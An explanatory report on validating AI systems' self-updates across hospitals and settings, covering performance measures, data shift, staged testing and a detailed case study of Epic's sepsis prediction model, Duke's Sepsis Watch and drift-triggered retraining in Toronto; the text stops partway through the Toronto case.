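# Validating an AI system's self-updates when populations, institutions and settings differ

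## What a self-update is and why a tested one can fail elsewhere

A self-update is a change to an AI system that the system itself produces from experience, such as patient records, users' ratings or transcripts of failed tasks. The change may affect millions of numbers inside a model or a single line of its instructions. Developers find self-updates attractive because conditions change after release. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) lists what changes around a hospital's prediction software: the patients, their environment, treatment habits, health policy, what patients want from their care, and the way staff record information. A locked model, one that does not change after release, tends to lose accuracy as these conditions change, but a system that keeps learning might stay accurate.

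The system might also learn something that holds only where it learned it. An update that improves results in one hospital, user group or city can make them worse in another, even when the tests were sound for the place where they were run. A site is one institution or location where the system runs, with its own people, records and habits. A version is the system as it stands between two updates, frozen so that testers can examine it.

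### What can change, and who changes it

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes self-updating for agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and acts by calling other software. It defines an update as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where Π is the current system, τ is the record of what it observed and did on a task, r is the feedback on that task, and Π′ is the system that takes on the next task. The procedure f then runs again on Π′, producing a chain of versions. Its objective is to maximize the total score over the tasks in the sequence. That total includes only tasks the system encounters, so nothing in the formula protects a site that contributes none.

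Five parts of a system are the usual candidates for change:

- Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Retraining alters them, and one round can shift the output for every case.
- A threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert or takes an action. Moving it changes who gets an alert while every risk score stays the same.
- Prompts are the standing instructions given to a language model. *ReCreate* (2026) describes methods, OPRO and REVOLVE among them, in which a model criticises and edits the prompt in repeated rounds.
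- Memory holds notes from earlier tasks. The system decides what to store, revise and discard, and later retrieves some of it.
- Tools are the programs an agent can call. Some agents expand and maintain their own set.

Gao and colleagues also say an agent can rewrite its architecture, meaning the control flow that connects these parts. They count a change as self-evolution only if it comes from the system's own experience and persists beyond the current task, and if the system has some way to start the learning itself. A user's one-off instruction doesn't qualify because it doesn't persist beyond the task.

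In a vendor's release, unlike a self-update, engineers collect the data, decide when to retrain, and ship the result. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such a release of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. Its makers retrained it, tested it on patients who did not appear in the training data, and compared its results in subgroups with the prior version's.

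Local fitting is also different from a self-update, because people retrain or adjust the model on one site's records before using it there. Lee, In and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, expect more from this approach in the near term than from using one model everywhere. They reviewed 59 publications on predicting lung and breathing complications around surgery, and only nine had tested a model at another institution. Local fitting and self-updates can overlap, since a system that refits itself every month at each hospital does both.

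Few deployed systems update themselves without human approval. Gao and colleagues call full autonomy an aspiration, not the current norm, and medicine is further from it. More than 1,500 devices that use machine learning had US clearance or authorisation by June 2026, but devices on the market are generally locked, as Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS*. China's regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that makers in the European Union often sell a static model because of the cost of a fresh assessment.

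Much of the evidence about updates comes from updates that people made. It is still relevant to self-updates, because a changed model is used on the same unfamiliar patients whoever changed it. But it can't show how well a system chooses its own changes, or how quickly mistakes accumulate when nobody reviews the changes.

### What "better" means

Most of the medical examples concern models that estimate each patient's probability of having or developing a condition. The most common performance measure for these models is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is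 to be malignant, in a case study of 894 women.

The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but the model would give a woman almost certain to have cancer a risk below 1%, and a doctor following it would advise against the more extensive operation. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would reveal this error. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition.

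Once a threshold turns probabilities into alerts, three more quantities matter. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of people without it who don't trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which nurses experience directly when they answer them.

The choice of measure matters more for a self-updating system than for a locked one, because the system will change itself in whatever way raises the score. Accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly. If 2% of patients have the condition, a model with 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity classifies 93.3% of patients correctly. An update that stopped all alerts would raise accuracy to 98%, but the system would no longer detect anyone with the condition. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities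 can score better than the correct one. Accuracy is not proper at most thresholds doctors would want to use. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks in people with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, weighted by the harm a false alert does.

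### Gain at one site and transfer to another

Once a performance measure is chosen, an update's gain at a site is the new version's performance there minus the old version's. An update transfers to a site if it improves on the old version there without unacceptable harm to any group.

An update can raise average accuracy at one site and lower it at another, even if it affects each group the same way everywhere. Suppose it improves accuracy by 4 points in group X and lowers it by 6 points in group Y. At a site where 80% of people belong to X, the average gain is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 points. Where only 30% belong to X, it is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3.0 points. The break-even share is 60%. Testers at the first site would correctly measure an improvement and approve the update. But one person in five there is in the group that loses 6 points, so whether the update is suitable for that site depends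 on whether anyone is prepared to accept that loss, not just on the average.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, set out what would have to be true before results from one population could stand in for results in another. Two conditions carry the argument. People with the same recorded features must have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. And every combination of features that occurs at the new site must be possible at the old one. If both hold, performance at the new site is an average of the errors measured at the old one, with weights that match the new site's people. The same goes for the difference between two versions:

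gain at site B = sum over kinds of case of (share of that kind at B) × (gain for that kind)

A test at site A yields a single average gain, weighted by A's share of each kind of case. If the gain is positive for some kinds of case and negative for others, that average doesn't determine whether the gain at B is positive or negative. If the outcomes condition fails, the gain for each kind of case may also differ at B, and reweighting A's records will not recover it. If B sees people whom A never sees, A's records can't supply their term in the sum. A positive gain at A therefore implies nothing about B until someone states and defends what the two sites share.

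Steingrimsson and colleagues use the term "prediction error modifier" for a feature along which a model's error varies. In their one-variable example, the error grows with the variable and the new population has more people with high values, so the model does worse there even though the relation between variable and outcome is unchanged. They propose weighting each test case from the old site by the odds that a person with the same features comes from the new site, which requires data on features from the new site but not on outcomes.

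In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) point out that the first condition can't be tested without outcomes from the new site. They propose assuming violations of various sizes and seeing how far the estimated performance moves, which shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

### How sites come to differ

Data shift is a difference between the data a version was built or tested on and the data it is used on. When the difference develops over time, it is called drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) presents enough cases to show that shift between hospitals is common.

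Case mix, the mix of people or situations at a site, is the most obvious cause. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, mean patient age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres. Models also rank patients less accurately when the patients are more alike. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from more uniform patients. This is one reason to compare two versions on the same patients at each site, as the definition of gain requires, rather than compare one version's scores across sites.

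Prevalence is the share of cases in which the condition is present. In the ovarian study it was 26% at specialist cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. The effect on alerts is large. Take 10,000 patients and the alert from above, with 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity:

| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 700 | 420 | 558 | 43% |
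| 2% | 200 | 120 | 588 | 17% |

At the second site staff answer nearly five false alerts for each correct one, although sensitivity and specificity are identical.

Differences in prevalence can also turn an improvement into a loss. Suppose an update raises sensitivity to 70% and lowers specificity to 92%. At 7% prevalence, it adds 70 correct alerts and 186 false ones, or 2.7 false alerts for each extra case found. At 2%, it adds 20 correct alerts and 196 false ones, or 9.8 for each extra case. Doctors who use ADNEX often act at a 10% risk of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine false positives per true one. By that standard, the update is worthwhile at 7% prevalence but not at 2%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity rarely stay the same across sites. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that places with very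 different prevalence may also differ in case mix.

Measurement and recording cause subtler problems. Researchers trained a model to find hip fractures on X-rays, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when they compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, barely above chance, when they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. The model seems to have relied heavily on such details. A system that updates itself at one hospital could easily learn a similar shortcut, because it raises the score there.

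Clinicians also differ in how they record data. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, and a follow-up survey found that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Better measurement at the new site does not necessarily help. According to *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, a model built on noisy measurements and then given precise ones tends to rank patients better, but its predicted risks are too close to the average.

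Sometimes the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome changes. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients were getting older, and riskier according to the model, while anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The AUROC showed no steady decline, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem. This change happened over time, but two hospitals at different stages of the same improvement would presumably differ in the same way.

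This kind of shift is also the hardest to detect automatically. Afdideh and colleagues compared 34 recorded features in batches of patients from two hospitals. With 25 patients per batch, their drift score separated the hospitals with an AUROC of 0.82, and with 100 or more it separated them perfectly. At 500 patients, their preset alarm caught every cross-hospital batch and raised no false alarms on same-hospital ones. But the score uses only inputs, so it would miss a change in outcomes among patients who looked the same.

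The last cause is how people use the system. General practitioners told researchers that CanRisk, an online tool for estimating the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, took longer to complete than a typical appointment. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, suggest that involving such users earlier and more closely might have eased the problem. They also say, more generally, that a prediction tool is inseparable from its context, including its users and their workflow. If doctors at a practice skip the tool, even an excellent update to the model has no benefit there. If staff act on predictions effectively, they prevent some of the predicted events, which makes the model look wrong. A system that retrains on those records learns partly from its own effects.

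These causes usually occur together, and their combined effect can make a model's performance vary widely between sites. One model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19 was validated in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. For a new cohort, the 95% prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, so a hospital adopting the model could expect anything from fewer than a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many. Van Calster and colleagues conclude in their 2023 article that no model is ever validated once and for all. They grant that good, similar results at tens of recent and varied sites would be reassuring. This seems right, because such results make the shared-conditions assumption more believable, even if they can't prove that it holds at the next site.

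### The checks, in order

Testers have six main ways to examine a new version, and they generally move from those that put nobody at risk to those that involve real use.

1. Simulation runs the version on artificial cases or in a modelled environment. It can expose failures in rare or dangerous situations, but only situations that the simulator's builders knew how to represent.
2. Retrospective replay runs the version over stored past cases in time order, as if it had been live. It shows whether the version would have beaten its predecessor on a site's real cases, but not what would have followed if different outputs had led people to act differently.
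3. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the version can act without touching real people or systems. It can reveal harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong files, but not how real users will respond.
4. A silent run applies the version to live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. It shows performance on the site's current case mix and records, but not what staff would do with the output.
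5. In supervised use, a person checks or can override each consequential output. This reveals confusion, overrides and excessive trust, but not how the system would fare once the checking stops.
6. Monitored release puts the version into ordinary use, with rollback, a return to the previous version, held ready. It can reveal rare harms and slow drift, but only after some of the harm has happened.

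Replay needs additional methods when a system recommends treatments, because the records contain only the outcomes of treatments that patients received. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use past decisions to estimate how a different way of deciding would have turned out. These estimates require their own causal assumptions.

The silent run is probably the most direct test of transfer, because it uses the new site's live cases at little risk to anyone. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that it captures the local case mix, equipment and workflow that older training data may lack. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* usefully adds a count of how often the model encounters patients of a kind it does not support. This count is a practical test of whether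 every kind of case at the new site could also occur at the old one. However, a silent run cannot establish, for instance, that pathologists would save time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes.

Practice is also uneven. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 qualifying evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true, which leaves some doubt about the labels behind those scores. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write them, would like silent trials to be mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

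Time is the main constraint on validating self-updates. A common rule of thumb is that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group to be trusted. At 2% prevalence, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients. A hospital unit that admits 100 patients a week would need about a year to reach the lower figure. By then, a system that updated itself every month would have replaced the version under test about a dozen times.

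Monitoring after release cannot fully make up for this either. Davis and colleagues observe that some shifts cannot be corrected until enough data from the new setting has accumulated, and that a statistically significant dip in performance can trigger an update that is not clinically needed. Each unnecessary update is another chance for bio-creep, in which quality gradually declines over a series of updates that each passed their own test.

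## A sepsis model updated for hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient is developing sepsis. Many US hospitals therefore use software that scans patients' records and raises alerts. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software has about 41% of the inpatient market, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022.

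Epic's engineers designed the revision, and each health system decided whether to adopt it, so it was not a self-update. But the case is unusually well documented, and one step, refitting the model to each site's own records, is close to what a self-updating system would do.

### The first version outside its development sites

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each recorded feature of a patient by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. During training, the penalty keeps the coefficients small so that the model doesn't fit the quirks of the data too closely. Every hospital received the same fixed coefficients. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according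 to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and measured an AUROC of 0.63. Alerts at a score of 6 or more flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, only 7% of sepsis cases.

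The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the outcome label, the rule for deciding which past patients count as sepsis cases and from what moment. He said Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh disagreed with Epic's definition but did not think the company had miscalculated. A later evaluation, which Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that version 1 had an AUROC of 0.62, but only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers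 counted only the scores from before treatment began.

Performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals in one network, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses at once. Its AUROC was 0.72 at a hospital where 4% of encounters involved sepsis and 0.54 at one where 12% did. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in sicker patients.

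*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven estimates of version 1's AUROC, covering 922,754 encounters. The pooled value was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), with the whole interval below the range Epic had reported. Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between estimates that chance doesn't explain, was 99.7%. With samples this large, chance explains very little, so even modest differences between hospitals push that share towards 100%. The spread of the estimates, from 0.54 to 0.72, is easier to interpret. However, nine of the eleven estimates come from the single network and the other two from Michigan, which limits the range of places they represent.

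### What version 2 changed

Epic made three changes at once. One was to replace the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Trees can pick up combinations that a regression misses unless someone adds them by hand, such as a fast heart rate mattering more when blood pressure is low.

Epic also replaced the outcome label with Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that researchers commonly use. In its usual computable form, a patient has sepsis if clinicians appear to suspect an infection, because they order a body fluid culture and give antibiotics, and if a standard organ dysfunction score worsens by at least two points around the same time. The label no longer depends on billing codes, but it still depends on clinicians' decisions, since a patient whom nobody tests or treats for infection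 can't count as a case.

The third change was local fitting. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, used about 250,000. Epic specified the model's structure, inputs and training settings, and Mass General Brigham matched each input to its own records and trained the model on them. People decided when to train the model and whether to switch it on.

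By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Old and new versions on the same patients

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. All four had used version 1 for alerts. After each system switched, version 2 triggered the alerts, while version 1 kept calculating scores that staff did not see. Both versions therefore scored the same patients, as the definition of an update's gain requires.

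| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One academic hospital | One academic hospital | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis among encounters scored | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
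| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 1's AUROC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four systems, on every measure and at every threshold. Its lowest AUROC at any site was about the same as version 1's highest.

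Several features of the study limit how much this proves. Only version 2 was live, and the outcome label depends on cultures and antibiotics. If a version 2 alert prompted a doctor to order both, it may have helped create the case it was credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates with historical ones and found no significant change, and the workflow around the alerts stayed the same. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They also audited version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group with markedly better or worse results than expected from its sepsis rate. But the audit didn't compare each group's results under the two versions, so it can't rule out that some group did worse under version 2. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

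Another limitation affects the four systems unequally. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour of care until a routine blood count comes back, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. This removed 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 therefore leaves out these patients, who got no usable warning. The difference presumably depends largely on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood.

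Results still varied widely after local fitting. Wong and colleagues point out that version 2 did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and suggest that infections caught outside hospital are easier to recognise than those that develop during a complicated stay. Some of the variation in AUROC may also reflect how many short visits each system counts. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and giving those patients low scores raises AUROC substantially. The median encounter lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and Emory, compared with 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon.

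These differences exist within hospitals too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that at one hospital, 95.1% of clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. An association can miss significance just because fewer patients were studied, so the percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. Still, only lactate, a blood marker, was associated with sepsis in all nine services examined.

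Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis but a lower positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were correct), because its specificity was lower. Per 10,000 encounters, Michigan's threshold would produce about 250 correct alerts and 1,600 false ones, and MetroHealth's about 110 correct and 400 false.

### Carrying a threshold to another site

To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would no longer alert on patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36, and it would catch fewer than 60% of cases. Emory would catch more than 60% at Michigan's threshold, but it would also flag more patients without sepsis than the 6% it flags at 37. Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 has the same problem as a shared default, because it is too high for Michigan to catch 60% of cases, while the other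 three systems could catch 60% at higher thresholds.

Another Epic tool, which predicts death within a year, shows how large the effect can be. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that used a threshold of 45. Among 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer, sensitivity was 63% and specificity was 70%. Among 215,731 adults aged 65 or older, sensitivity was 23% and specificity was 98%. A hospital that applied the cancer clinic's threshold to all older adults would miss more than three-quarters of the deaths.

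Thresholds transfer poorly between hospitals, partly because patients differ and partly because of the scores themselves. Dutta and colleagues note that a version 2 score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each health system in the four-site study had fitted its own copy of the model, so two identical patients could receive different scores in Ann Arbor and Atlanta.

The same thing can happen at one hospital when its model is updated. Suppose a refit ranks patients slightly better but lowers every score by a third. An unchanged threshold of 30 would now be as strict as 45 was before, so the hospital would catch fewer cases even though the AUROC rose. Anyone who lets a model refit itself therefore has to check or reset the threshold each time, and test the model and threshold together.

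A single threshold may not suit even one hospital system. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 across all encounters and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Even at 18, the model would have flagged 35.7% of those admissions, and about four in five alerts would have been wrong.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

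Those figures come from a silent run of 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals between March and August 2024. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis. These included SEP-1, the basis for US hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, a public-health surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value at the best-balanced threshold | Median warning time |
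|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model, patients and scores were the same in every row, but the AUROC varied by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst systems in the four-site study. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently could therefore report very different results for a model that works equally well at both. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest share of correct alerts, partly because more than twice as many encounters meet its criteria.

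If a self-updating system were trained on Sepsis-3 but regulators judged the hospital on SEP-1, an update could improve the system's performance on Sepsis-3 and worsen the SEP-1 results the hospital reports. Two teams that both say they use Sepsis-3 may also be measuring different things. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that small differences in how researchers apply the definition can change results considerably.

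The measured accuracy of the model also depends on whether it is assessed per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied a silent run of version 2 at three hospitals of the Tufts system, also around Boston. Tufts had not fitted the model to its own records. When the researchers took one peak score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Per-patient scoring gives better figures partly because it does not count false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis. The hourly figures are probably closer to what a nurse on the ward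 would experience.

The difference between 0.86 at Tufts and 0.89 at Mass General Brigham doesn't reliably measure the benefit of local fitting, because Tufts used a simpler measure of organ dysfunction and a different time window. The four-site study can't measure that benefit either, because all its sites had fitted the model before using it.

An early-warning model also needs to alert clinicians before they suspect sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC under Sepsis-3 remained high when the researchers used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors may order when they begin to suspect sepsis. Version 2 is clearly better than version 1 here, but some of its accuracy still seems to depend on clinicians' suspicions.

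### What a fifth site could expect

A prediction interval gives the likely range of AUROC for a single new site, such as a fifth system, which the average over four systems does not. Calculating the interval on the logit scale, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), keeps it from going past 1 because that scale stretches the values near 1.

1. On this scale the four AUROCs, 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, become 1.52, 1.73, 2.20 and 2.44.
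2. Their mean is 1.97 and their standard deviation is 0.42.
3. For a 95% interval from four observations, the multiplier is 3.18. The half-width is 3.18 × 0.42 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 1.50.
4. The interval therefore runs from 0.47 to 3.48, which converts back to AUROCs of about 0.62 to 0.97.

Performance at a fifth hospital system could fall anywhere from version 1's level at Michigan to near-perfect ranking. This interval is wide mostly because there are so few sites. With the same spread across a very large number of systems, it would be about 0.76 to 0.94. Adding Mass General Brigham's 0.89, which also comes from a locally fitted model and the Sepsis-3 definition, narrows the original interval to about 0.71 to 0.96.

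The calculation ignores sampling error within each site, which has little effect because that error is only about 0.01 in each AUROC. It also assumes that the logits follow a normal distribution, and four points are too few to check this. The weakest assumption is that the sites are a random sample of those that might adopt the model. They are large hospital systems with researchers able to run such a study, and the model's AUROC at a small rural hospital could easily fall outside the interval.

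The interval measures how well version 2 ranks patients, not whether it would beat version 1 at the fifth site. Version 2 beat version 1 at all four sites, but that count alone rules out very little. If the update failed at half of all sites, four randomly chosen ones would still all show a win about 6% of the time. The size and consistency of the gains are more persuasive. It would be surprising if version 2 did worse than version 1 at many hospitals that had fitted it properly, but a hospital can't tell from these results how many false alerts it would get.

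### A model that kept its accuracy elsewhere

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is the main example of a sepsis model that performed well outside the health system where it was developed. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence, and was trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes such results as uncommon.

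The contrast with Epic's model is less stark than it looks. Sepsis Watch was tested only on emergency-department patients, in the first 36 hours of each encounter. Epic's version 2 also does best in emergency departments, with an AUROC of 0.90 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours. The researchers also used a definition of sepsis that Duke had developed earlier, and the four departments belong to one organisation, so their records and habits are probably more alike than those of four separate health systems.

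Even so, the same alert policy would have worked very differently across the four departments. In an earlier preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the same team set a threshold at each department so that 20% of alerts would be correct. The model then detected 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at Green, one of the two standalone departments, even though Green had the highest AUROC of the four (0.960). The researchers recommend setting the final threshold only after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians check the patients the model flags.

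Sepsis Watch shows that local fitting isn't always necessary to rank patients well by risk. A hospital that can get an AUROC above 0.9 from an unchanged model might reasonably prefer it, since a fixed model is easier to test than one that changes.

### Validating at every site, and again later

Results like these have led some researchers to propose recurring local validation, rather than relying on one external validation to clear a model for use everywhere. Each site tests the model on its own patients before using it, then repeats the test for as long as the model is in use. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, notes growing calls for this approach. Si and colleagues also say that validation must be repeated as populations and care practices change. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run Epic's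 tools silently, and to budget for a full local validation and ongoing monitoring.

A hospital deciding whether to switch on version 2 needs to know the model's AUROC, threshold and alert load at its own site, and it can measure all of them by running the model silently for a few months. Studies at other hospitals narrow the possible values much less, as the prediction interval shows.

The most obvious objection is the work involved. Valan and colleagues note that local fitting takes additional expertise, staff and computing. For validation at Mass General Brigham, the team also had to extract the records, translate three definitions of sepsis into database queries and check a sample of 35 patient records by hand. A hospital using a dozen prediction tools would have to do something similar for each, and repeat it after every update. Tools like these are widely used at hospitals that have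 never tested them locally, which suggests that many lack the staff or don't see the need.

Small hospitals have too few sepsis cases to test frequent updates, and money can't solve that. Two of the hospitals in the Mass General Brigham run were critical access hospitals, a US category of small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, with 102 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 and 19 under SEP-1. At that rate, they would need nearly two and a half years to collect 100 SEP-1 cases between them, and about 17 months to reach the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for local fitting. A monthly test of a monthly update would be feasible at Emory, which recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months, but meaningless at either small hospital.

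Small hospitals could pool their records, but they would then have to assume that they resemble each other, which is the kind of assumption local validation is supposed to make unnecessary. A more cautious option is to give them fewer updates, and only ones that have already worked at many varied sites. Local validation therefore can't fully replace studies across institutions, which Lee and colleagues consider particularly important when a model will be used outside the institution that built it.

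Repeating the test also gets harder once a model is live, because its alerts influence treatment and therefore the records used in the next test. The four-site study suggests a partial remedy, which is to keep the previous version running silently after each update. This takes few resources and gives staff a comparison on current patients, as well as a version to return to if the new one does worse. But the live alerts still influence the records, and the comparison can't show when both versions are getting worse. To detect that, someone still has to check the scores against what happened to patients. Whether a drop in performance should trigger retraining, and what US rules let a maker change at one site but not another, are separate questions.

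## Retraining triggered by drift in seven Toronto hospitals

Hospital staff decided when to move to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. A system that updates itself needs a rule for when to do so, preferably one that works before recent patients' outcomes are known. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule on stored records from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto-area hospitals. Every day, software compared recent patients with earlier ones, and it retrained a model when the two groups differed too much.

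The researchers wrote the rule and chose its settings, but nobody reviewed individual updates, so this case is closer to a self-update than Epic's. However, it was a simulation, and no hospital used the model on live patients.

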